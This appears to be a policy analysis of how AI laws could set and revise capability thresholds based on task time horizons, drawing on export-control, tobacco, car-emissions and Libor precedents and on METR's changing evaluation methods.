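The House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the clearest updating rule, a yearly adjustment of its 10^25 figure. This duty is firmer than the European Commission's because it doesn't depend on a finding that a change is necessary. Yearly adjustment also suits compute fairly well. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, the figure falls behind by a factor of four before the next adjustment. A time-horizon threshold adjusted yearly would fall behind by a factor of eight if time horizons doubled every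 four months (d = 4).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his own outline for federal legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November (Amodei, 2026). He calls for companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit evaluators who work inside the company. He would also set a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and tie the overall pace of development to progress on safeguards. The last proposal would need a capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the government could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Press accounts of the essay give no number for these limits and no procedure for revising them.

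The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a highly capable new model may help build later ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, though this partisan website is the only source for that detail. Such a power would let officials lengthen the delay without deciding what task-completion time horizon is dangerous. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts consider the whole proposal too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

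They would still have to decide which models must wait. Anthropic's own trial version of the wait lasts 14 days and, in Freedom Bunker's account, applies to newly trained models that advance the frontier. This trigger updates itself, because each record raises the level the next model must exceed to be covered. Like a threshold pegged at exactly the current frontier, it would exempt a second model as capable as the record holder, even though that model could help build a successor just as well.

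Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes and supports that passage. SB 53 could make it harder for California to exceed the floor, because the state's department must align its recommended definitions with any federal one, to the extent that this serves the purposes of the state law. If Congress adopted a number and then failed to update it, the department would have to explain why California should not copy it.

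OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen the rules as capabilities evolve. It presents this as a general principle and promises concrete proposals on pacing later.

### Export limits on computers

Revised compute thresholds for AI have hardly any history, but American officials spent years revising another number in a field that grew exponentially. During the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers because foreign governments could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. For a single processor the rating was

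R × (1/3 + w/96)

where R is the number of operations per second in millions and w is the length in bits of the numbers the processor handles. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two thirds. If several processors shared one memory, each one after the first counted at 75%. Two processors rated at 1,000 MTOPS made a computer of 1,750, and three made one of 2,500.

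In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Exporters needed a licence to send these countries a machine above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian use, or above 2,000 for military use. Russian nuclear weapons laboratories then obtained American computers without licences, and in late 1997 Congress tightened the rules. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department ten days before shipping any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and they needed a licence if one of the agencies involved objected.

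Congress let the President raise the 2,000 level, but first required a report on the foreign availability of the newly exempt machines, their possible military uses and the effect on national security. A new level took effect 180 days after Congress received the report. At the end of 2000, Congress cut this waiting period to 60 days.

| President announces new level | Level takes effect | Notification level (MTOPS) | Increase |
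|---|---|---|---|
| (set by Congress in 1997) | February 1998 | 2,000 | |
| July 1999 | January 2000 | 6,500 | 3.3-fold |
| February 2000 | August 2000 | 12,500 | 1.9-fold |
| August 2000 | February 2001 | 28,000 | 2.2-fold |
| January 2001 | March 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | March 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |

The revisions came late and then in quick succession. The figure of 2,000 MTOPS had been in the rules since January 1996, four years before the first increase took effect. If computer performance doubled every 18 months, a common estimate for the period, computers became about six times as fast over those four years. By autumn 1999 Apple was advertising an ordinary desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a machine that the government classed as a weapon. Over the next 26 months, the notification level rose 95-fold, doubling about every four months, which was far faster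 than computer performance was growing.

Part of that was catching up, but the waiting period made it worse. President Clinton announced a level of 85,000 in January 2001, when the 28,000 level he had announced the previous summer was still not in force. Exporters had waited half a year for the 28,000 level, which officials already considered obsolete, and it then lasted less than a month.

### How officials justified the increases

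The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), examined the revisions several times. Its 1998 review looked at the 1996 levels, which relied heavily on a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart. They had argued that an export threshold makes sense only between two bounds. The lower bound is the performance of machines so common, small and easy to resell that no government can track them. The upper bound is the performance that important military applications require. If the lower bound rises above the upper bound, the control no longer achieves anything.

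GAO accepted that the study was the main basis for the decision but found that the study lacked empirical evidence that machines at the new levels were uncontrollable and had not examined how countries of concern would use them. In 1999 GAO found that the President's report on the first increase had not fully covered the subjects Congress required. In 2002 it made a similar criticism of the increase to 190,000 and called for more thorough analysis.

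The administrations mostly argued that faster machines were on the market or soon would be, and that American companies would lose sales to competitors. These were serious arguments, since a control has little effect if buyers can get the same machine elsewhere. But officials said far less about the danger, even though a computer fast enough to help design a warhead in 1996 was still fast enough in 2002. The threshold was at first based largely on risk, but it came to follow the speed of computers on the market.

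A time-horizon threshold could change in the same way. An agency could use published scores to show that many companies have models above eight hours, but nobody can yet say precisely which harms an eight-hour model makes more likely. The evidence that is easier to get therefore supports raising the threshold, and the companies that want it raised are well placed to supply it. A legislature could require a finding about harm before any increase. Congress did roughly that in 1997, but two successive presidents submitted reports that GAO considered incomplete, and the new levels took effect anyway.

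### Why the metric failed

GAO's most damaging criticism, in December 2000, was that the MTOPS limits applied to individual computers, although a buyer could connect many uncontrolled ones into a cluster. Under the later limit of 190,000 MTOPS, twenty machines of 10,000 each would have had a nominal total of 200,000, but none would have needed a licence. The cluster would have been slower than this total suggests because its machines had to exchange data over a network, but this mattered little for problems that divide easily into separate pieces. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective and MTOPS was an outdated measure, and it recommended that a panel of experts look for alternatives.

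The limit of 190,000 MTOPS stayed in place for four years. In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors, which specialised supercomputers used, and by 0.3 for other processors. The first limit in the new unit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a machine with ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion actual operations per second. The weighting made the rule stricter for specialised computers than for mass-market ones, but the rule did not prevent anyone from buying ordinary machines and connecting them.

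The counterpart for AI is a group of agents that divide a project among themselves. Suppose a law requires a licence above a 40-hour time horizon, and a company runs a hundred copies of a 20-hour model, some planning the work and others doing or checking the pieces. A test of one copy would give 20 hours, but the group might complete tasks that would take a person 60 hours, though many projects are hard to divide. The remedy would be to test the whole system with the number of copies its operator uses. But an operator can change that number in minutes, whereas someone expanding a cluster had to buy more computers.

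### Adjusting the timetable

A procedure that was tolerable for computers would be too slow for time horizons, which double much faster than computer performance did. With an 18-month doubling time, computer performance improved by about 26% during the 180-day wait. Over the same period, the frontier time horizon would grow 2.8-fold if it doubled every 4 months and 1.8-fold if it doubled every 7 months.

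| Delay in computer controls | Equivalent delay at d = 4 | Equivalent delay at d = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 13 days | 23 days |
| 180 days | 40 days | 70 days |
| Four years | 11 months | 19 months |

An equivalent delay is how long the time horizon would take to grow as much as computer performance did. Thirteen days is hardly enough for a congressional committee to read a report and hold a hearing. A legislature that wanted the same kind of check would have to either accept a more outdated threshold or let the new one take effect immediately and keep the power to overturn it later.

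The computer controls were simpler in another respect, because a machine's rating followed from its technical specifications. Officials argued about where the limit should be, but seldom about how fast a given computer was. An agency revising a time-horizon threshold would face arguments about both the limit and the time horizon of a given model.

### Limits on American agencies

Export officials also had the advantage of not having to follow the usual American rulemaking process. Most federal agencies must follow it, and a regulator of frontier AI would have to as well unless Congress exempted it.

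The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a statute that lets an agency make rules must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has applied this test leniently since 1935, the only year in which it struck down statutes for failing it. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it let the Environmental Protection Agency set air-quality limits at the level needed to protect public health, although Congress had supplied no number. In 2025 it upheld the fund that subsidises telephone and internet service under the same test. An act would very probably pass if it told an agency to set a time-horizon threshold that covers the models most likely to cause catastrophic harm, and listed the factors to weigh. Letting a private evaluator set the threshold would raise separate problems.

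The Court is stricter when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance that Congress has not clearly granted. This was why it rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). If an act lets an agency revise the time-horizon threshold for a duty to report, moving that threshold from 8 hours to 20 would be an ordinary use of the power. If the agency instead required a licence for models with time horizons above 20 hours, a court would find no clear authority for that in the statute.

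An agency with this power normally has to use notice-and-comment rulemaking. It publishes a proposal, lets anyone comment, and answers the important objections when it issues the final rule. The White House also reviews significant proposals and final rules before they are published. A final rule usually can't take effect until 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is economically major. The 16 rules GAO reviewed in 2009 took about four years on average from start to publication, and the quickest took about one. GAO picked them as case studies, so the average may not be typical, and a rule that changes one number should be simpler than most. But even in one year, the frontier time horizon would grow 8-fold at d = 4 and 3.3-fold at d = 7.

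Agencies can skip notice and comment for "good cause", for example in an emergency. Judges read this exception narrowly, and an agency that had watched time horizons double every few months would struggle to argue that the next doubling was unexpected. It would be safer for Congress to prescribe a short procedure in the statute, perhaps with 30 days for comments and a fixed date for the decision.

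Companies can then challenge the rule in court. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

How *Loper Bright* affects a threshold depends on how Congress writes the act. If the act applies to "frontier models" without defining them, and an agency announces that this means models with time horizons above eight hours, a judge no longer has to defer to that reading. Congress can instead direct the agency to set the number of hours by rule. *Loper Bright* explicitly allows such delegations, and the judge then checks whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. The decision is therefore a strong reason to include explicit revision clauses, but a much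 weaker reason to oppose agency revision.

An agency must still base its number on evidence and explain the choice, and if it changes an existing number, it must take account of companies that relied on the old one. A developer could point out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours and ask why the agency chose 20 hours instead of 12. But since 1983 the Supreme Court has told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency that published its data, admitted the uncertainty and explained why it preferred to err in one direction would have a reasonable chance of winning.

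An agency that successfully defends a threshold in court may have to defend it again. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the usual six-year limit for challenging a federal rule starts when the rule first harms the company that sues. An AI developer founded in 2030 could therefore challenge a threshold set in 2027, if it were still in force.

Congress can also overturn a revision under the Congressional Review Act by passing a joint resolution, which the President must sign unless Congress overrides a veto. The agency then cannot issue a rule in "substantially the same" form unless a new statute authorizes it. If Congress rejected an increase in the threshold from 8 hours to 20, it would be unclear whether the agency could propose 15 hours the following year, and the outdated 8-hour threshold would remain in force during any legal dispute.

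## Writing an outside evaluator's method into law

An agency that sets a threshold in hours also has to tell developers how to measure a model's time horizon. The easiest way is to refer to METR's method, because METR publishes the best-known time horizons. But METR changed its method three times in 2026, and each change could move an unchanged model across a legal threshold.

### One model, several scores

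Suppose a law applies to every model with a 50% time horizon above 300 minutes. Whether it covers Claude Opus 4.5 depends on the version of the test.

| Version of the test | Score in minutes | Above 300? |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 289 | No |
| Original suite, run on new testing software | 270 | No |
| January 2026 suite | 320 | Yes |
| January 2026 suite after the March correction | 256 to 320 | Only if the correction cut the score by less than 6.25% |

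The range in the last row follows from METR's statement that the correction lowered recent models' scores by up to 20%.

In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or the human completion time of another 53. The tasks it removed or rewrote were mostly confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. When it ran the old tasks on both programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

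GPT-5's score rose from 138 minutes to 214, a much larger gain than Claude Opus 4.5's. A law with a three-hour threshold would therefore have begun to cover GPT-5 almost six months after its release.

The March correction fixed an error in how METR fitted its curves. A penalty on steep curves had made all the curves slightly too flat. A flatter curve falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so for a strong model it reaches 50% success at a longer task. Removing the penalty reduced Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes.

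More changes of this kind are likely, because METR has good reasons to consider several. METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve, and the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable ones. A version that gives every model the same slope predicted unseen results best. The current version can also lower a model's time horizon when the model does better on short tasks. If Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it did not, its time horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9.

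The human times may also be revised. METR estimates that correcting errors in them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out no change or a cut of 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that taking failed human attempts into account raises time horizons by 28% to 47%.

The November suite changed the tasks again, adding much longer ones and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one that involved scoring philosophical arguments. If an evaluator counted such tasks towards the time horizon, models would get lower scores than on a suite made up only of programming tasks. A law that sets a threshold in hours therefore also has to specify which tasks count.

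### Where the January suite stops working

A suite can measure a model's time horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. The January suite has no task longer than 30 hours. On METR's curve with a slope of k = 1, a model with a 40-hour time horizon would succeed on 57% of its attempts at 30-hour tasks, and one with an 80-hour time horizon on 73%. With ten such tasks, the evaluator would expect about six successes from the first model and seven from the second, so whether a model crossed a legal threshold of 60 hours would depend on about one task.

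METR released the suite on 29 January 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it nearly saturated, and on 8 May METR added its warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR then had no reliable way to measure the frontier until it released the new suite on 20 November, six and a half months later. Over that period, the frontier time horizon would have grown about threefold if the doubling time d was four months and 1.9-fold if d was seven.

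A law tied to the January suite could still apply a low threshold such as four hours, but not one of 40 hours.

### Static and dynamic reference

A law makes a static reference when it adopts one dated edition of an outside document, such as "METR's time-horizon method of 29 January 2026". It makes a dynamic reference when it adopts whatever edition is current, as it would by naming "METR's current method".

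With a static reference, developers know the test in advance, and nobody outside the government can change their duties. But the law also keeps any mistakes in the edition it cites. If it had cited METR's January release, officials would have had to keep penalising steep curves even after METR stopped doing so less than five weeks later. They would also have had to rely on the small sample of human testers that Witkin criticises and on a task suite that became too easy for the best models within months.

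Under a dynamic reference, the correction would have taken legal effect at once. But METR's staff could also have made Claude Opus 4.5 subject to a 300-minute law in January, without a hearing, by improving their tasks. METR has no reason to consider legal effects when it revises a research tool, and it acknowledges that it updates its pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria. That is acceptable for research, but a company that suddenly needed a licence as a result could fairly object.

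US federal agencies can use only static references. Under the Office of the Federal Register's regulations (1 CFR part 51), an agency that incorporates an outside publication into a rule adopts only the approved edition, and it has to amend the rule to adopt a later one. If an agency had proposed the January suite the day METR released it and then taken a year over notice and comment, the final rule would have adopted a suite that METR had already replaced.

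The same regulations require the publication to be reasonably available to the people it affects. METR keeps most of its tasks secret, so an agency would have to show that developers could understand and use the method without seeing those tasks.

### How much a private body may decide

The Federal Register's regulations don't bind Congress, so it could write a dynamic reference into a statute. The constitutional objection is that a private organisation would be making law. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down an act that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a new coal law in which private boards only proposed prices and a federal commission decided. The Court used similar reasoning in 2025 to uphold the telephone and internet subsidy fund, since the private company that runs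 the fund answers to the Federal Communications Commission.

METR doesn't compete with the companies it tests, so a law that refers to its method is less objectionable than the law that gave coal producers power over their rivals. It would still be safer for METR to propose an edition of the method and for a federal agency to adopt it.

Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law is a closer precedent because it used both a numerical threshold and a private body's measuring method. If a doctor rated a worker's impairment below 50%, the employer could limit further benefits to 500 weeks. The doctor had to use "the most recent edition" of the American Medical Association's guides. The fourth edition was current when the legislature passed this provision in 1996, but Mary Ann Protz's doctor used the sixth and rated her at 10%.

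In 2017 the state's Supreme Court struck down the provision because the legislature had given the medical association power to change the law. The following year the legislature passed a replacement that specified a particular printing of the sixth edition and lowered the threshold from 50% to 35%. The sixth edition tended to give lower ratings, so more workers would have lost benefits if the threshold had stayed at 50%.

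In the EU, the main limit comes from *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steel companies a levy on scrap metal. An Italian company challenged its bill, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour, holding that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion over policy.

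An outside evaluator can run a fixed test and report the score within that limit. Letting it choose new tasks is harder to defend, because the choice can raise one model's score by 55% and there are few objective criteria for reviewing it. The Commission could keep the decision by adopting a specific, dated edition of the test through a delegated act, but that edition could be out of date before the procedure finished.

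The EU's harmonised standards show how officials can approve private documents more routinely. The Commission asks one of three recognised European bodies to write a standard, assesses the result and lists a dated edition in the Official Journal. A company that follows that edition is presumed to comply with the law, but companies may choose to show compliance in another way. When a new edition replaces an old one, the Commission can let companies use either for a while.

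METR isn't one of the three European standards bodies. The AI Act also uses harmonised standards to show how providers can meet their duties, not which models those duties cover. The bodies work slowly, too. They missed an April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems, which was one reason for the later deadlines in the Digital Omnibus. A time-horizon law could adopt the practice of listing dated editions without using those bodies. The statute would let an agency approve an evaluator's new edition by a short published order, after checking how it changes the scores.

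### Cigarette limits and an unpublished method

The EU's 2014 Tobacco Products Directive limits a cigarette's emissions to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. For the measuring methods, it refers to standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which sells its standards.

Under those standards, a machine smokes the cigarette without covering the tiny ventilation holes in the filter, so fresh air dilutes the smoke. Smokers cover some of the holes with their fingers and lips. When the Dutch public health institute repeated the measurements with the holes closed, nearly all of the 100 cigarettes it tested exceeded the limits. The youth smoking prevention foundation Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd and several other organisations then asked the Dutch authorities to take off the market any cigarettes that exceeded the limits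 in normal use.

In February 2022, the Court of Justice accepted that EU legislators may refer to ISO's methods, and that tobacco companies' participation in ISO's work didn't invalidate the directive. But it held that a standard can bind the public generally only if the EU publishes it in the Official Journal. The ISO standards could still bind the manufacturers, who could obtain the official text through national standards bodies, but not the foundation. If the Dutch court found that the ISO methods didn't apply, any other method would have to suit cigarettes as people are meant to use them, and be designed for a high level of health protection.

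The 10-milligram limit stayed the same, but the dispute over the filter holes determined whether ordinary cigarettes were legal. An argument about an AI model's tools could have the same effect. Suppose a developer tests its model with basic software and reports a time horizon of seven hours, under an eight-hour threshold. A campaign group might show that customers use better software and that the model reaches twelve hours with it. If the official method were unpublished, the developer could have trouble relying on it against the group in an EU court.

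The official text should therefore specify everything except the tasks themselves, including the success rate, the curve and its weights, the tools and running budget, the treatment of cheating, and the method for converting people's completion times into task lengths. Most of this material already exists because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data.

### Converting the limits on car emissions

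When the EU replaced its laboratory test for cars, it already had limits based on the old test. The new test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), has higher speeds and harder acceleration than the old New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), and the same car usually emits more carbon dioxide on it. WLTP became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later.

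Legislators had already set a target of 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for the average new car from 2020, measured on the NEDC test. Applying the same figure to WLTP results would have made the target much stricter without a vote. The law therefore required the Commission to keep the requirements at "comparable stringency" under the two tests.

For several years each new car needed both figures. A laboratory measured it on WLTP, and a computer program called CO2MPAS used the results to calculate what it would have emitted on NEDC. If the program's figure was more than 4% above the one the manufacturer had declared, the car had to go through an actual NEDC test. Then, for 2021, the EU converted each manufacturer's target:

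new target = old target × (W / N)

W and N are the average emissions of the manufacturer's 2020 cars on the WLTP and NEDC tests. If W was 120 grams, N was 100 grams and the old target was 95 grams, the new target was 114 grams.

The formula gave manufacturers a reason to report high WLTP emissions, because a larger W would loosen later targets. In 2018 the Commission found that the values manufacturers declared averaged about 4.5% above the ones they had measured. In the example, overstating W by that much would have raised the target from 114 grams to 119. The EU responded by calculating the 2025 and 2030 targets from a baseline of measured values.

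### A conversion rule for time horizons

A time-horizon law could use almost the same procedure. When an evaluator proposes a new suite, it tests a group of models on both the old and the new one, and the agency multiplies the threshold by the typical ratio between the scores:

H_new = H_old × (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_n)^(1/n)

Here r is one model's new score divided by its old score, and n is the number of models. The geometric mean treats a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite changes. METR's January figures show how the rule would have worked.

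| Model | Original suite (minutes) | January suite (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

With the five newest models, the mean ratio is 1.23, and a threshold of 300 minutes becomes 368. Claude Opus 4.5 is then below the threshold on both suites. If the agency also included the two versions of GPT-4, the mean would be 0.96 and the new threshold 289 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 would be above it. The old models' scores provide little information about tasks that take five hours, so the law should limit the comparison to models near the threshold. Four models are within a factor of four of 300 minutes on the old suite, and using only those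 would give a threshold of 381 minutes.

The agency would also have to choose the models before anyone knew their new scores, and the evaluator would have to give them the same tools and budget on both suites. Otherwise a developer could raise its models' scores on only the new suite, which would loosen the threshold, much as the car manufacturers did. One ratio for the whole industry weakens this incentive, because each developer controls only some of the scores.

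Overlap testing requires access to old models, but companies withdraw them. METR re-scored only 14 of the 33 models it had tested on the original suite, in part because some were no longer publicly available. The law would need to require developers to keep retired models accessible to the evaluator for a few years.

Whether to convert a threshold after a correction depends on why legislators chose it. If they chose 300 minutes to cover models like Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had scored at 320, and the March correction then lowered that score to 290, the threshold should fall in proportion, to about 272, so that the law still covers the model. But if they chose 300 minutes after studying what an attacker could do with a task of that length, the threshold should stay the same, and a model whose corrected score falls below it should become exempt. Recording the reason in the statute would make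 the decision easier.

The method also works only for models that both suites can measure. Car regulators could meet this condition because NEDC could still test the newest car in 2020, but AI regulators may not be able to. The January suite couldn't reliably measure the models for which METR needed its successor, so there is no reliable old score to convert for a 40-hour threshold. An agency could avoid this problem by requiring work on a new edition to start when the frontier reaches a quarter of the longest time horizon the current edition can measure. That would leave two doublings, or eight months at d = 4, before the frontier reaches that limit. Under this rule, work on the January suite's successor would have been due to start by the day the suite came out, because the frontier was already above five hours and a quarter of the suite's 16-hour limit is four.

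### Keeping the tasks secret

Publishing the tasks would let developers train their models on them, and high scores would be weaker evidence of what a model can do on other tasks. About 15% of the January suite is public, including all five of its long machine-learning research tasks. METR reports that excluding the public tasks lowers the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. A law with an eight-hour threshold would therefore cover the model if it were measured on the full suite, but not if it were measured only on the unpublished tasks.

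Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine because the model does well on similar optimisation work in other tests. That is plausible, but a regulator should not have to rely on a developer's assurance.

Testing a model on secret tasks requires sending them to the computers that run it, which often belong to its developer. METR uses its private tasks only with services that promise to keep no data. A statute could prohibit those services from storing the tasks or training on them, with penalties for violations and a right to inspect the logs.

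A developer still needs a way to challenge its score. A court could let independent experts examine the tasks and the recorded runs under a confidentiality order, and tell the developer's lawyers which tasks decided the result. The evaluator could later retire those tasks and publish them. A 1979 New York law requires college admission test companies to disclose questions after students have taken the test, but those companies can write new questions cheaply. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so publishing five a year would use up about a sixth of them each year, and skilled people would need days to write each replacement.

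### An evaluator that depends on the developers

METR can test a public model much as a customer would, but its most important work requires unreleased models and internal data. Mother Jones reports that companies still decide whether to give METR access to these, and that critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on it for access.

Anthropic redacted parts of the study of its research speed, which gives the critics some support. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

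METR told Mother Jones that it takes no money from AI companies and tries to be open about the terms of its investigations because it considers minimising such pressures extremely important. It said that none of its employees had equity in Anthropic at the time, and its updated policy would now require someone with a job offer to withdraw from the project. In the Anthropic study, METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

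This answers the concern about money well but only partly answers the one about access. A company that disliked a report could still refuse the next study, and METR's openness about the redactions doesn't let anyone else check the evidence. Infobae reports that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal. METR can't solve that problem alone, because only a law can compel a developer to open its records.

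A statute that relied on an outside evaluator would therefore need to give that evaluator a right of access to covered models, including unreleased ones, and let the regulator see the unredacted evidence. Developers could pay for the tests through a fee to the agency, which would choose the evaluator. To protect the evaluator's independence, the statute could follow the tobacco directive, under which governments approve the laboratories that verify emissions and the tobacco industry may not own or control them.

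The law would also have to require someone to test every covered model. METR, a research institute with limited staff, reasonably skips some releases, but a developer can't wait indefinitely to learn whether it needs a licence. An agency could test the models itself or, if METR were willing, hire it under a contract with deadlines.

Finally, METR could close, lose its funding or move on to other research. Financial regulators dealt with a similar risk when they ended Libor, an interest rate that banks had helped to calculate and some had manipulated. Many contracts relied on Libor and provided no workable alternative. In 2022 Congress replaced it in those contracts with a rate based on actual loans, plus a fixed adjustment to keep payments comparable. For the three-month dollar rate, the adjustment was 0.26161 percentage points, the median difference between the two rates over five years.

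Congress could calculate that adjustment because both rates had existed at the same time. A replacement for METR would need a similar overlap, so a second evaluator should test some of the same models every year while METR is still operating. METR's switch to Inspect makes this easier, since anyone can run that software, but someone would also have to preserve the secret tasks and the details of the human attempts. METR could deposit copies with the agency, which would give them to the second evaluator if METR stopped.

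## Lead time, grace periods and models already on the market

A law that sets a time-horizon threshold and a test for measuring it must also state when developers have to comply and how it treats models already on the market. Suppose an act passed in January 2027 requires an independent audit of every model with a time horizon above 40 hours, starting in January 2028. Those twelve months are the lead time, the interval between the announcement of a threshold and the date it takes effect. If a company's new model crosses 40 hours in March 2028 and the company has until June to deliver the audit, those three months are a grace period. If the act exempts models that were on the market before January 2028, it grandfathers them.

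The lead time runs once for everyone, a new grace period starts whenever a model crosses the threshold, and an exemption for older models may never end.

### How much growth a delay allows

During a delay of L months, the frontier grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). The table applies this to delays in existing AI laws.

| Delay | Growth at d = 4 months | Growth at d = 7 months | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
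| 2 weeks | 1.08-fold | 1.05-fold | Notifying the European Commission that a model meets the AI Act's compute threshold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | From the signing of California's SB 53 to its start in January 2026 |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | From the signing of New York's RAISE Act to its start in January 2027 |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold | Extra time for general-purpose models on the EU market before August 2025 |

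If a legislature chooses 40 hours because the best models have just reached that level, and then allows a year's lead time, the frontier will be at 320 hours when the rule takes effect if d = 4, or 131 hours if d = 7. The legislature can allow for this in a frontier-based threshold by starting from a forecast for the later date. It can't do so in a risk-based threshold, where the number stays the same and developers may lawfully release models several times above it before the rule takes effect.

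### When a warning has to come

The same formula in reverse gives an early-warning trigger. To leave L months before the frontier reaches H, preparations have to start when the frontier is at

H_w = H / 2^(L/d)

Suppose lawmakers want a year's warning before the frontier time horizon reaches 167 hours, or one month of work. If the horizon doubles every four months (d = 4), it grows eightfold in that year, so the trigger has to be about 21 hours. If it doubles every seven months (d = 7), the trigger can be about 51 hours.

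At d = 4, the frontier would have grown from 16 hours in April 2026 to more than 21 hours around the start of June. Naam relays Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, which is also above 21 hours but below 51. The warning is therefore overdue on the fast trend but isn't needed until about April 2027 on the slow one.

Lawmakers who can't tell which trend will hold should choose the lower trigger. A 51-hour trigger gives them less than seven months' warning instead of twelve if the doubling time is really four months. A 21-hour trigger gives them 21 months if the doubling time is seven months, and the nine extra months of preparation do little harm. Lawmakers also shouldn't count on a slowdown. Infobae reports that METR, after its study of Anthropic, saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though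 it had little confidence in that conclusion.

Late measurements shorten the warning. METR notes that it may not have a figure for some time after a model's release. If scores typically appear two months late, the trigger has to allow for 14 months of growth, which lowers it to 15 hours at d = 4 and 42 hours at d = 7. A large jump between models also shortens the warning. If one release raises the frontier from 20 hours to 40, only about eight months remain before it reaches 167 hours at d = 4.

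One precaution is to act on the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the central estimate. Claude Mythos Preview's interval went up to 55 hours, so the model would have set off either trigger in April 2026. This precaution is acceptable if the trigger only requires an agency to hire staff, build longer tasks and draft rules, since a false alarm would then waste some public money. It would be much harder to justify if the trigger imposed duties on developers.

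The trigger must also use the same success rate as the threshold. On the chart that Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of only 4 hours at 80% success. At d = 4, that horizon would reach 21 hours around the end of January 2027, so a warning for a threshold of 167 hours at 80% success is not yet due.

### What the delays in AI laws are for

The AI Act's two weeks are only for filing a notice. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a provider should estimate its training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then, possibly months before there is a model to release. A developer can't calculate a model's time horizon before training it, so a time-horizon law would have to start the notice period at a test result. It would also need a deadline for testing, such as 30 days after the main training run,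 or a developer could postpone the notice by postponing the test.

The Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. Much of that year went into writing the code of practice, which sets out how providers can meet the duties. The code came out on 10 July 2025, so providers had the final version for about three weeks before the duties began. A long lead time can therefore leave providers little time to prepare if officials spend most of it deciding what the law requires.

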